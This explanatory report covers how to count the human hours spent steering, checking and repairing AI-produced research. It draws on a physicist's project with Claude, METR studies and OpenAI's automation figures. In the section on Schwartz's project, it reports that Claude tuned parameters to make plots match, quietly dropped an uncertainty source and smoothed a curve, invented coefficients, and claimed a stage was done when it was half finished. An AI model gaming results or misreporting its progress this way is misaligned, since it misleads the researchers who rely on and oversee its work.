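# Counting human supervision, review and verification time in AI-produced research

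## Why human hours have to be counted

In AI-produced research, an AI system does much of the work that a scientist, mathematician or engineer would otherwise have done, such as writing code, running experiments, analysing data, drafting papers and proving theorems. People still spend time choosing the problem, explaining it, stepping in when the system goes wrong, and deciding afterwards whether the output is correct. Comparing those hours with the hours the same result would have taken without AI measures how much human work the AI has replaced.

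By late 2026, most AI systems that produce research are agents, which use tools to carry out many steps towards a goal without a prompt for each step. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote, changed and ran training scripts across more than 220 experiments. *PaperClaw* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from a field of study, proposes and tests a hypothesis, and produces a finished paper. The evidence that these papers are strong comes from another language model acting as judge, so it is weak evidence of how a human referee would rate them.

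In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model that it had given roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, whereas experts typically need months or years to review a major result before they accept it. One day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42% of the main results are available in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. This spares human readers from checking some of the logic, but somebody still has to judge whether a result is new and important.

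AI companies also use agents to do the research and engineering that produce new AI systems, which is called AI R&D automation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October agents completed on their own 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

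### What people still do

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) points out that in the best-known demonstrations of autonomous research, a human chose the research area and which results to present. The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole machine-learning papers, worked within a subfield that its user specified, and the team behind its second version picked the most promising complete output to submit. The paper's own experiment gave the agent more freedom. People set a broad area in one or two sentences, the agent chose its question, and the report included every run. Yet over 13 development runs, changes to those sentences coincided with large shifts in the topics of the agent's questions. Whoever rewrote the sentences was directing the research, even though the final instruction is short.

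People are also needed to judge the output. The contribution statement in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), from the AI Scientist's team, credits members with reading and validating many AI-generated papers to select submissions, and with checking the code behind them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), an author of one of the original papers reviewed the agents' versions. Statements of this kind record who did the work but not how long it took.

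The division of labour inside OpenAI looks similar, with small changes between models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that, for GPT-6 Astra, researchers on pre-training (the first long stage of a model's training) credited people with every idea they identified as central. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, pre-training researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. Agents also frequently require close supervision when carrying out research, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), because an assignment that looks complete can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction.

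### The terms of the account

Human hours are all the time people spend working on an AI-assisted result, from setting the problem to accepting the output.

Suppose a researcher wants to repeat a published analysis on newer data, which would take her 40 hours by hand. Those 40 hours are the unaided baseline, meaning the human hours the same result would have taken without AI. Once the AI has done the job, this number can only be estimated. Her first attempt with an agent fails and takes four hours of her time. On the second, she spends three hours choosing the data, briefing the agent and redirecting it while it works. This is steering time, which covers choosing the problem, giving context, prompting and correcting the AI. The agent delivers a finished analysis after running for two hours.

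She then spends six hours reading the code and recomputing the main numbers. This is verification time, the time spent reviewing an output and establishing whether it is correct. She finds that the agent has dropped a group of records, and she needs another five hours of rework to repair the analysis and redo the figures.

Comparing her 40 unaided hours with the agent's two gives an apparent gain of 38 hours, which counts only the time spent producing the output. Her own time with the agent, including steering, verification, rework and the failed attempt, comes to 18 hours, so the net gain is 22 hours, 16 fewer than the apparent gain. The human-time ratio, human hours with AI divided by the unaided baseline, is 18/40, or 0.45. She still saves more than half her time, but a smaller baseline or a harder check could eliminate the gain.

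Over many projects, the useful figure is hours per result, which is the human hours spent on all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of accepted results. An accepted result is an output that has passed a stated standard of checking. The standard must be stated because any group can lower its hours per result by accepting more outputs.

### The clock and the ledger

In *Counting the Bandages*, the independent researcher Lijo (2026) distinguishes two ways of timing work. On what he calls the stopwatch view, time saved is the difference between how long the task takes without the tool and how long it takes with it. On the ledger view, time saved is the difference between two whole workflows, each timed until somebody uses the output, and it has to be considered alongside the errors each workflow lets through. Some of the time that seems saved has only moved from writing to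 reading, or from the person who made a mistake to the person who finds it.

Lijo separates the views with a thought experiment. Two analysts get the same AI draft of a one-page brief that uses figures from three companies' filings. Writing the brief by hand would take 90 minutes. The first analyst checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes.

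Measured by time spent so far, the second analyst has saved 84 minutes and the first 56. The first analyst's saving is real, but the second has saved nothing yet because the brief still has to be checked. Lijo describes the 28-minute difference as a loan against two wrong figures, at an interest rate that depends on who finds them. If a colleague later loses two hours tracing those figures, the brief will have taken 126 minutes of people's time, more than writing it by hand. Each wrong figure is an escaped defect, an error that remains in a result after somebody has accepted it. The postponed check becomes verification debt as soon as people begin to rely on the brief.

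The minutes for the two analysts are hypothetical, but the example shows that ranking workers by time alone puts the careless one first, even when the timing is accurate. Published speed claims have the same ambiguity. For example, the hundredfold speedup announced for GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks, leaves out the time an expert spends on review.

The second analyst may have been right to skip the check. If the AI seldom errs on such briefs and a wrong figure is quick to correct, checking can take more time than it saves. But liking a draft doesn't show how often similar drafts are wrong. To know that, someone must first have checked a good number of them, and those hours should be counted too.

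This accounting is not biased against AI, because it also covers the mistakes of people working by hand. Lijo wants an independent auditor to examine the final work from both workflows without knowing which is which. Lijo defines a defect as anything the task's owner would send back, such as a wrong figure, a failing test or a fabricated citation. If an AI caught its user's errors, the audit would show an improvement in quality. Measuring time alone would miss both that improvement and any damage the AI did.

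The main advantage of measuring time is that it is easy. Anyone can time a task, while an audit needs experts and an agreed idea of what counts as an error. But errors that escape review can go unnoticed for a long time if nobody looks for them. *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a study of 2.5 million papers that found fake references in nearly 3,000 biomedical ones, including 79 systematic reviews, which pool earlier findings and often inform medical guidelines. Journals had retracted or corrected only 1.6% of the flagged papers, none because of the references. The link to AI is an inference, based on a rate of fabricated citations in 2025 that was more than 12 times that of 2023. Whoever invented the references, a count of the authors' hours up to publication leaves out the burden on later readers.

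### Who needs the figure

A research group has to count human hours to decide whether AI is worth the money. Agents are no longer a negligible expense. At list prices, OpenAI puts its median researcher's daily use at $2,400 in October 2026, and use at the 90th percentile at $23,000. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, but an outside group would. That group needs to know how many hours it gets back on its own tasks after its own checking, which it can't learn from an apparent gain or a benchmark score.

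When a laboratory reports how far it has automated its research, the easiest numbers to collect describe the machines. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports a September figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour at OpenAI's research organisation. An agent-workday measures effort, so readers cannot tell from the figure whether that effort replaced a day of a researcher's work or produced something that a researcher spent a day repairing. OpenAI cautioned that its usage and output figures are easier to collect than to interpret, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

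In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect automation to shift researchers' work towards verifying that AI systems have designed and run experiments correctly. They propose that companies track how researchers divide their time and how many AI-generated outputs turn out to have defects. A company needs both measures to see whether human review is keeping pace with what the agents produce.

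Governments can use the figure to help judge whether AI is close to doing AI research without people. They currently have little evidence. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from the companies. The report suggests tracking, among other signs, how often humans review or intervene in the tasks they delegate to AI. OpenAI argues that AI laboratories should have to track and publish indicators of this kind.

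Counting human hours matters for proposals to slow AI development because a slowdown needs a trigger. The workshop warned that as AI research becomes more automated, people understand and control less of the process and have less time to respond to its results. Both dangers would be close if the human hours behind each advance fell towards zero, so those hours are a natural candidate for the trigger.

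Experts disagree about whether human hours will fall to almost nothing. In one scenario Toner and colleagues describe, AI takes over a growing share of the research, progress compounds, and human involvement drops towards zero. In another, AI speeds up coding and experiments, but people remain the bottleneck on the work it cannot do. In a third, progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can handle. The workshop's participants doubted that early data could settle the question, because each side can dismiss contrary evidence as temporary.

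A running record of human hours would at least show whether the hours spent per result are rising or falling. They can fall because agents need less direction and make fewer mistakes, or because a laboratory under pressure from its competitors has stopped checking. Distinguishing between these cases also requires a count of the defects that escaped review.

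## Deciding which hours to charge

Two groups can do identical work and report very different human hours if one starts counting at the first prompt and the other starts when somebody picks the problem. Most of the difference disappears if both groups count every hour a person spends obtaining, checking or delivering the result, and include in the unaided baseline any of these stages that would also be needed without AI.

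A physics paper is a good test of the rule because its author described the work in unusual detail. In the last two weeks of December 2025, Harvard professor Matthew Schwartz tried to get Claude Opus 4.5 to carry out a whole research calculation. He allowed himself only text prompts, so he could not edit a file or paste in a calculation of his own. His account, *Vibe physics*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, covers the project from the choice of problem to the final plots.

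### From the problem to the referees

The count starts with the time spent choosing the problem, which is steering time even if no AI is running yet. Schwartz chose to predict the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles from a collision, near a point where the usual approximations break down. He was confident he could do the calculation himself. *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026), the finished paper, extends a method he had already developed with two colleagues. A choice like this takes skill, and it saves time later, because an expert can check a familiar kind of calculation faster than an unfamiliar one.

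The next stage is preparing context and tools. Schwartz asked Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 for plans, then had the models merge them, producing 102 tasks in seven stages. He also wrote standing instructions that forbade Claude to use stock phrases to skip steps. The chargeable hours are those people spend on plans and instructions, on gathering papers and data, and on installing software. Someone working by hand would need the papers and data but not the instructions, so only part of this stage belongs in the baseline.

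Prompting includes reading one reply in order to write the next prompt. The reading usually takes longer than the typing.

Monitoring counts when a person has to watch. During Claude's first pass through the seven stages, which took about two and a half hours, Claude said it was ready for the second stage after finishing 7 of the first stage's 14 tasks. Schwartz noticed because he was following along. Waiting doesn't count if the person is free to do something else. *Some HEP-TH News* reports that when people at Anthropic had Claude attempt a very long particle-physics calculation in 2026, they told it to keep working while they slept. The hours they slept shouldn't count. Someone who switches between several projects has to divide their time among them. By March, Schwartz typically had four or five projects running at once.

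The total includes time spent on corrections, whether they happen as steering or as rework. A correction can take much less time than the checking that leads to it. In Schwartz's project, the most serious error was in the formula from which all the later results followed. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz needed hours to establish that this was the problem, then one prompt to get Claude to derive the missing piece and recalculate.

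Verification took up much of the project. By the end of the third day Claude had written a 20-page draft, which soon looked professional. When Schwartz read it carefully, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors. When he asked for a plot with an uncertainty band built from three sources, Claude dropped one because it judged the variations too large, then smoothed the curve. In documents meant to verify the formulas, it invented coefficients that were not in the paper. Getting the results right took about a week.

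All of that is verification time, and so is checking that finds nothing. Schwartz had to keep asking Claude to check again until it reported no new errors, and the last round took him time too. A group that logs only the checks that catch something will underestimate the time it needs before it can trust an output.

The count should also include time spent rewriting for readers, because a result nobody else can follow isn't finished. In early 2026 an internal OpenAI model ran for 12 hours to prove a formula about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The physicists then spent a week breaking down the solution, checking it by hand and turning it into a paper, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026). If all four physicists who worked with the model spent that week on it full time, they put in 160 hours. Schwartz spent his rewriting time asking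 Claude to improve the prose and move labels slightly left or right. His ban on editing files may have lengthened this stage. He has since gone back to writing his papers himself because he enjoys it.

The last stage is answering referees. The count should include the authors' time for replies, new calculations and revisions. If the group's stated standard is acceptance by a journal, the paper is not an accepted result until the authors have done this work. Schwartz's account includes no hours for it. He used a different standard, his own satisfaction that the calculation was right, which is legitimate for a physicist of his experience.

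### Disputed hours

The count includes all hours spent on failed and abandoned attempts. Before the main project, Schwartz gave all the leading models a single prompt asking for the complete paper, and they all failed. In March he wrote that most of his current attempts at ambitious problems also fail. Suppose a researcher drops four projects after 20 hours each and finishes a fifth in 55. She has spent 135 hours per result, although counting only the published paper would give 55. The baseline needs to include these hours too, since people working by hand also abandon projects.

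A group should spread set-up and learning time over the projects that benefit from it. Ntampaka, Burke-Spolaor and colleagues (2026), in *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group*, point out that using AI effectively takes practice, and that current models may waste more time than they save on some tasks. If a group spends 40 hours learning a tool and uses it for ten projects, it should charge four hours to each, or 20 hours each if it changes tools after two projects. The group can't know in advance how many projects will use a tool, so it should keep these hours in a pool and revise each project's share as it goes.

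Some review would have been necessary without AI. Schwartz says he would also have had to check everything in a first project with a graduate student. Researchers should count all the review time for the AI project and list the extra separately. If a colleague needs two hours to review an analysis done by hand and six to review an agent's version, the AI project's total is six hours, the baseline includes two, and the extra is four. Counting only the four would hide how much time the group needs for review, and leaving the two out of the baseline would make ordinary review look like extra work caused by AI.

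A group can also lower its own count of hours by passing work to other people. For the long calculation at Anthropic, the staff's prompts contained little more than a statement of the problem and encouragement to carry on. They then sent the result to Lance Dixon, a physicist who had techniques for validating it. His hours count as much as theirs, as do those of the specialists who helped when Schwartz took his methods into other fields in the summer of 2026. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) explains that Claude's findings in those fields were often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable until experts steered the work towards questions that mattered to them. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist* reports that an ecologist told him one finding would probably meet with indifference, then helped turn it into a better model.

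A fair count keeps two subtotals, one for the group and one for outsiders. A group deciding whether to keep using a tool can look at its own subtotal, but both are needed to support a claim that AI has made science faster. Referees' hours belong in the outsiders' subtotal, and the baseline should include the time they ordinarily spend reviewing. The count of human hours ends at acceptance, so the time maintainers later spend repairing accepted code and readers spend tracing an error in a published paper should appear below the total, as time spent on defects missed before acceptance.

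The cost of computing belongs in a money column. Anthropic's long calculation, for example, used one to two thousand dollars' worth of Claude time. If such costs were converted into hours at a researcher's wage, a fall in the price of computing would look like a fall in human work. Fees for AI reviewers go in the same column, but the time people spend reading the AI reviews counts as verification time. Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check Claude's detailed calculations before he did. The models caught one another's errors, and GPT solved the hardest integral, but Schwartz also found a few places where all three had missed terms, so their agreement could not replace his own check.

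### Verification debt

Some checking doesn't appear in the hours because nobody has done it yet. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) describes a way to track it. People put off checking because evaluating an answer takes longer than generating it. A short reply from a model can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, and a claim that an expert can assess in minutes may take a novice days.

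Verification debt means that the grounds for relying on an output are incomplete, though the output can still be correct. A researcher can keep an unchecked idea for months without incurring this debt, as long as she treats the idea as provisional. She incurs it once she designs an experiment around the idea or uses it as a premise for another claim. The debt becomes more dangerous with each further step, because an error would spoil more work and the original basis becomes harder to reconstruct.

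To keep the debt visible, Celik and Al-Hashimi propose a map of the project that links its questions, claims, sources, assumptions, tests and outcomes. Each entry records whether a person or an AI system contributed it, who has checked it, and when. If a check fails, the researchers can follow the links to everything that depends on the faulty entry. Before each important decision, at what Celik and Al-Hashimi call a decision gate, the researchers must either finish the checks that the next stage depends on or have an accountable person explicitly accept the remaining debt.

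Such a map could have helped catch Schwartz's faulty formula. The rest of the calculation depended on that formula, so a gate there would have required a check before Claude built a draft on it. The check might still have missed the error, since the formula looked natural and Schwartz himself didn't see the problem straight away. Celik and Al-Hashimi concede that recording a check can hide the fact that it was superficial, and they present the framework as a proposal that still needs testing. The time spent keeping the map up to date should also be counted in the human hours.

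They suggest measuring the debt by the number and age of unchecked entries, the consequences of an error in them, how much other work depends on them, and the time needed to resolve them. That time can go straight into an account of hours. The researcher in the earlier example would have needed 40 hours to do her analysis by hand. If she had put the agent's version into a grant application before checking it, she would have spent seven hours by then, four on the failed attempt and three on steering, and would seem to have saved 33.

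She still has to check the analysis, however, which she expects to take six hours. If about half of such analyses need five hours of repair, she should add another two and a half for expected rework. That leaves eight and a half hours of outstanding work, so she can claim a provisional gain of at most 24.5 hours. After she does the check, finds the dropped records and repairs the analysis, she replaces the estimate with the 11 hours she actually spent, and the gain becomes 22 hours. The work stays outstanding until somebody does it, even if she submits a paper first, because the unchecked claims then pass to referees, who have less time and less context than she had.

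### How large was the speed-up?

The appendix that Anthropic published with Schwartz's account lists 270 Claude sessions, 51,248 messages and 110 drafts. Claude read about 27.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, and wrote about 8.6 million. The simulations took about 40 hours of processor time. Schwartz estimates that he spent 50 to 60 hours overseeing the project.

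Only the last figure measures human work. The message count can't be used to estimate it, since 51,248 messages in 60 hours would be one every four seconds, far more than Schwartz could have typed. He doesn't divide the 50 to 60 hours by stage or say whether they include choosing the problem or the failed attempts with a single prompt. In the paper he thanks two physicists for helpful discussions, but the figure is for his own oversight and probably doesn't include their time.

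As baselines, he estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months without AI, or one to two years with a second-year graduate student. He concludes that AI accelerated his research tenfold. The table shows how much that number changes with the baseline and with what is counted. His estimates are all in calendar time, so the rows in working hours assume a 40-hour week, a 2,000-hour year for the student, and one hour of supervision a week for 50 weeks a year.

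| What the comparison counts | Without AI | With AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time to the first draft, Schwartz alone | 13–22 weeks | 3 days | 30–51 |
| Calendar time to the finished paper, Schwartz alone | 13–22 weeks | 2 weeks | 6.5–11 |
| Calendar time to the finished paper, with a student | 52–104 weeks | 2 weeks | 26–52 |
| Working hours, Schwartz alone and full time | 520–880 | 50–60 | 9–18 |
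| Working hours, Schwartz alone at a quarter of his time | 130–220 | 50–60 | 2–4 |
| Working hours of Schwartz and a student together | 2,050–4,100 | 50–60 | 34–82 |
| Schwartz's own hours when he supervises a student | 50–100 | 50–60 | 0.8–2 |

A tenfold speed-up is near the top of the range for calendar time compared with working alone. The thirtyfold to fiftyfold figure in the first row is only an apparent gain, because it counts time up to a draft whose central formula was wrong. In working hours, the speed-up depends on how much of those three to five months he would have spent on this calculation. Professors teach and run other projects, so a quarter of his time may be a more accurate estimate than all of it, and the speed-up could then be as low as two. Any hours missing from the 50 to 60 would also matter more in that case. Adding twenty hours for colleagues, set-up and referees would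 reduce the range from 2–4 to about 1.6–3.

Claude may have saved the professor no time compared with working with a student. The saving is in the student's hours, which would have produced a trained physicist as well as a paper. Charging all of those hours to the paper overstates the AI's advantage, but there is no clean way to split them between the paper and the training. A group that exists partly to train people should report this comparison separately, not as its headline figure.

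Schwartz also has some interest in reporting a large number. The blog post *ai and practice of theoretical physics* (2026) notes that he is "not exactly unbiased" and that he ends an essay on Anthropic's site by recommending a Claude subscription. Other physicists can check the calculation because the paper is public, but not the oversight hours or the baselines, which are his own estimates. Still, he reports the faked plot and the wrong formula at length, which he would have left out if he were only promoting Claude.

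### Whether the supervision was the physics

The essay *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (2026), by an astrophysicist who regularly uses AI agents, draws a different lesson from the project, that "the supervision is the physics". Schwartz caught the errors because decades of doing such calculations by hand had taught him which checks to demand and roughly what the answer should look like. A first-year student with the same tool would have produced a wrong paper, and neither the student nor the tool would have detected the errors. On this view, Schwartz himself did the difficult part of the work that the account credits to Claude.

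The objection that supervision was the physics is right when aimed at the claim that AI can do physics on its own, and Schwartz agrees with it. He writes that language models cannot yet do original theoretical research autonomously, and that he found expertise essential for judging Claude's accuracy. The objection is weaker against the speed-up. If supervision was the physics, then Schwartz did the physics in 50 to 60 hours, which the account already counts. The engineer Karthik Duraisamy makes much the same point in *The final few feet*. He writes that the last stretch of Schwartz's project took hours of expert verification that no agent can yet replace, but that an expert who guides the AI can still work much faster.

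His decades of training shouldn't be counted in the 50 to 60 hours either. He would have needed the same training to do the calculation alone, so it makes no difference when that is the baseline. The essay's criticism holds in full when someone uses his figures to predict what a student could do with Claude, because the student would lack that training.

The essay also argues that better models will not make supervision unnecessary but will only widen the range of problems a supervised agent can tackle, because somebody must still know what the answer should look like. The long calculation at Anthropic in 2026 partly contradicts this. Claude needed almost no steering, although the problem was exactly specified and Claude seems to have used known methods. The result still went to an expert who had his own means of checking it. Steering time can evidently fall a long way on a problem of that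 kind, while verification still depends on somebody's training.

Verification hours can mislead when the checker doesn't know the subject. NDTV Profit reports that Schwartz later produced 36 manuscripts across 18 fields over three months in 2026. He admits that he can judge Claude's claims in his own field but tends to agree with them in unfamiliar ones. Because agreeing takes very little time, his verification hours per manuscript could be lowest in the fields where his checks are least reliable. An account of hours should therefore also record who did the checking and whether they knew the subject.

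## Recording the hours

Schwartz reports a single total of 50 to 60 hours. To separate steering time from checking time, a group has to record its hours during the work or very soon afterwards. It can use any of five instruments.

| Instrument | What it records | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diary kept during the work | Minutes and their purpose, including reading on paper and thinking | Whatever people forget to enter | A few minutes per person per day |
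| Survey afterwards | Impressions and rough shares of time, from many people | Actual minutes | Little per person, plus payment for outsiders |
| Screen recording, coded by activity | Each action, and the reason for it if the person labels it herself | Work away from the screen | More time than the recorded session itself |
| Reconstruction from chat and agent logs | When somebody typed, and to which agent | Reading, planning and checking outside the tool | Almost nothing to collect, some effort to analyse |
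| Software that classifies activity | Shares of screen time, continuously | Mental effort and thinking away from the screen | Development, and some of the staff's privacy |

### Asking people

Diaries work best when people do one thing at a time. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, began an experiment in August 2025 in which it paid 57 open-source developers to record how long their tasks took with and without AI. It now considers the times unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. Some of these developers found their time hard to report because they often did unrelated work while an agent was running.

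Writing down activities instead of start and finish times avoids counting unrelated work. A developer who briefs an agent at 10:00, answers email for 40 minutes and accepts the result at 11:00 has spent 20 minutes on the task, but a diary with only start and finish times would show an hour.

Surveys reach more people, but their numbers are less reliable. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the medians for the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. These answers can all be true because speed and value are different quantities. The answers about working time are harder to defend. By far the most common fault METR flagged was that the lowest shares a person gave for separate activities added up to 150% or more of their time, which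 is impossible. In an earlier METR experiment, developers also misjudged how AI had changed their own speed.

Chan and colleagues point out that once AI has taken over a task completely, researchers may stop thinking of it as part of their job and leave it out of their survey answers. Surveys can still show which kinds of work people believe have changed, and a company can survey its own staff with little expense beyond their time. METR, by contrast, paid about 70% of its participants an average of $200 each, or almost $50,000 in total.

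### Coding what happens on the screen

An early example of activity coding dates from 2022, when AI programming assistants mostly suggested how to continue the code a programmer was typing. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) recorded 21 programmers working on short tasks with one such assistant, GitHub Copilot. Within minutes of finishing, each programmer watched the recording and assigned one of 12 activities to every stretch between two events, such as a suggestion appearing and the programmer accepting it. The programmers did the labelling themselves because some of the activities, such as accepting a suggestion with the intention of checking it later, are states of mind that an outside observer could not have identified.

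Programmers using Copilot spent an average of 22.4% of the session verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity. Writing new code took 14%. Verifying and editing suggestions together took 34.3%, and all Copilot-related work took 51.5% once the time spent writing prompts, waiting for suggestions and putting off checks is included. In this report's terms, these activities cover steering, verification and rework. Nobody did the tasks without Copilot, so these shares can't be used to tell whether it saved time.

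The recordings also show how a simple log undercounts checking when it measures only the time between a suggestion appearing and the programmer accepting it. For suggestions that programmers accepted and meant to check later, that method gives an average of 3.3 seconds. Including the checking after acceptance raises the average to 15.2 seconds. This later checking mattered, since programmers went on to edit 53% of the suggestions whose checks they had put off, compared with 18% of those they had verified first.

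The percentages are a poor guide to work with agents, which deliver hours of work at a time instead of a few lines. More than half of the programmers had also never used Copilot. The method is time-consuming too. Each participant spent about an hour, including instructions and a questionnaire, for an average of 12 minutes of coding. Labelling all of a 50-hour project this way could take longer than the project. A group could instead record 20 randomly chosen quarter-hours, five hours in all, and use them to check a quicker method.

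Chan and colleagues, in their March 2026 proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), want software to do the labelling. Their eighth metric, which they nickname "AI-powered Toggl" after a commercial time tracker, would have an AI system classify what is on a researcher's screen. One group of categories covers ordinary research:

- writing and debugging code
- designing experiments and forming hypotheses
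- running and monitoring experiments
- analysing results
- reading papers
- designing systems
- meetings
- setting up infrastructure and tools.

The other group covers work with AI: prompting or directing coding assistants, reviewing AI output, and debugging an AI system's behaviour or output. The company would then report the mean and median share of time spent on each category and track them over time.

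Chan and colleagues would regard a shift of time from the first group to the second as strong evidence that AI is automating research. Shifts within the second group are also informative. If the share of time spent prompting falls while the share spent reviewing stays level, the agents probably need less steering. If both shares fall, they don't show whether the agents improved or people stopped checking. A company can also change how people spend their time by changing its priorities, even if the agents' abilities stay the same.

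The software would miss an idea that came to a researcher on a walk, and it would record an hour of tiring review the same as an hour of easy coding. It might also confuse a published paper with an agent's draft when both are PDFs. Staff may object to a program that reads their screens, and detailed breakdowns could reveal a company's strategy to competitors. Classifying the screen on the researcher's own computer and keeping only daily totals would reduce both problems.

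Percentages are also the wrong unit for recording hours. A researcher who reviews AI output for 10 hours in a 40-hour week spends 25% of her time on it. If her week grows to 50 hours and she still reviews for 10, the share drops to 20%. To calculate hours per result, the software would have to store total hours and the project each hour belonged to. Chan and colleagues rate the idea as moderately feasible, but the software does not exist yet.

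### Estimates from logs

Chat and agent logs already exist, so they are the easiest source to use and cover the most work. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) uses 100,000 Claude.ai conversations. Claude read each transcript and estimated how many hours a competent professional would have needed to do the tasks without AI and how many minutes the user had spent on them. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%.

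The second estimate is the weak one, because Claude inferred the user's minutes from the number and complexity of the messages and from realistic reading and typing speeds. Claude was also prompted to allow for relevant work outside the conversation, such as running code, but could only guess at it. Anthropic says its method can't account for the validation of Claude's work, among other things. A 90-minute task cut by 80% takes 18 minutes. If the user then spends half an hour checking the answer against her own files, the total is 48 minutes and the saving falls to 47%.

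Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with tracked completion times. Claude ranked the tasks by length almost as well as the developers did, with a correlation of 0.44 against their 0.50, which supports using Claude to compare the length of tasks. But Anthropic had no records for checking estimates of the time its users spent, which is the human time to be counted.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) measures people's time from timestamps in 5,305 transcripts, which seven of METR's technical staff produced in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It divides the day into ten-minute windows and counts each window in which the person typed at least one message. An AI judge estimates how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful output alone, so failed attempts add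 to the time with AI but not to the time without it. Dividing the time without AI by the time with it gave factors of about 1.5 to 13 for the seven people.

METR treats these factors as soft upper bounds on how much more productive its staff became, because people give agents low-value jobs they would otherwise have skipped and the judge tends to overestimate how long the work would take unaided. The transcripts also leave out meetings, work with other AI tools and everything people did by hand. If someone saves time by a factor of four during four hours with the agent and then spends four hours in meetings, the factor for the whole day is only 2.5.

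The method also leaves out time spent reading without typing. In the most extreme session METR describes, the user typed two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools. The judge estimated that the work would have taken 785 minutes unaided and that the agent reduced this by a factor of 196, so the method counted about four minutes of the user's time. Reading the evaluation carefully would probably have taken longer, but a window without a typed message counts as zero. Several other sessions with very large factors relied on plans written beforehand. The time spent on those plans should count toward the same results, but session-by-session accounting records it under another session or not at all.

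A log of finished work can omit human time. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had AI judges estimate how many hours each code change accepted into OpenAI's public Codex repository would have taken without AI, then spread those hours evenly over the days on which the contributor had worked on the change. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the core contributors' working days had more than 24 estimated hours. These estimates are an upper bound on time saved and don't measure how long the contributors worked.

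### Where to cut an idle gap

Anyone who turns timestamps into hours has to decide what happened between them. Suppose a researcher sends an agent messages at 9:00, 9:04, 9:10, 9:32, 9:37, 10:25 and 10:30. The gaps are 4, 6, 22, 5, 48 and 5 minutes. If the analyst counts every gap up to a cut-off and drops the longer ones, the same morning gives very different totals:

| Longest gap counted | Time charged |
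|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 90 minutes |

She spent the 22-minute gap reading the agent's code and the 48-minute gap in a seminar, so 42 minutes is the correct total up to her last message. No cut-off can reliably separate work from other activity, because the difference depends on what she was doing during each gap. A short cut-off would leave out her reading, and a long one would count the seminar as project time. METR's ten-minute windows would give 50 minutes.

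A workable rule is to count gaps of up to ten minutes, ask the person on the same day about gaps of ten minutes to an hour, and drop longer ones unless she has noted some work. Here, the rule counts 20 minutes automatically, and her answers to two questions bring the total to 42. If the log is old and nobody remembers, the group should report the range from 20 to 90 minutes. It should also use the same rule every year, because moving the cut-off from ten minutes to thirty would more than double the time counted for this morning, even though the work was the same.

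The largest omission may be work done after the last message. If she spends the next 40 minutes recomputing the main numbers in her own notebook, the true total is 82 minutes, but the gaps between messages include none of those 40. People often verify a result after finishing with the agent, so they should always log the final check by hand.

### One hour, five agents

A person who supervises five agents for an hour has worked for one hour, but adding up the five sessions would give five. In METR's data, the heaviest user averaged 11.3 hours a day with Claude Code and had an average of 2.3 main agents running at a time. If his agents ran only during those hours, adding up their sessions would give a total of about 26 hours a day.

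If all five agents work on the same result, that result gets all 60 minutes, even if the agents make five parallel attempts and four fail. The hour needs dividing only when the agents work on different results. METR's rule for single sessions is to split each ten-minute window equally among the sessions in which the person was active during that window. The table applies this rule to five agents, A to E, each working on a different result.

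| Minutes | What the person did | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Wrote to all five agents | 2 minutes to each |
| 10–20 | Wrote to A | 10 to A |
| 20–30 | Wrote to A and B | 5 to each |
| 30–40 | Read C's report without typing | 10 to C, from her diary |
| 40–50 | Wrote to C and D | 5 to each |
| 50–60 | Wrote to A | 10 to A |

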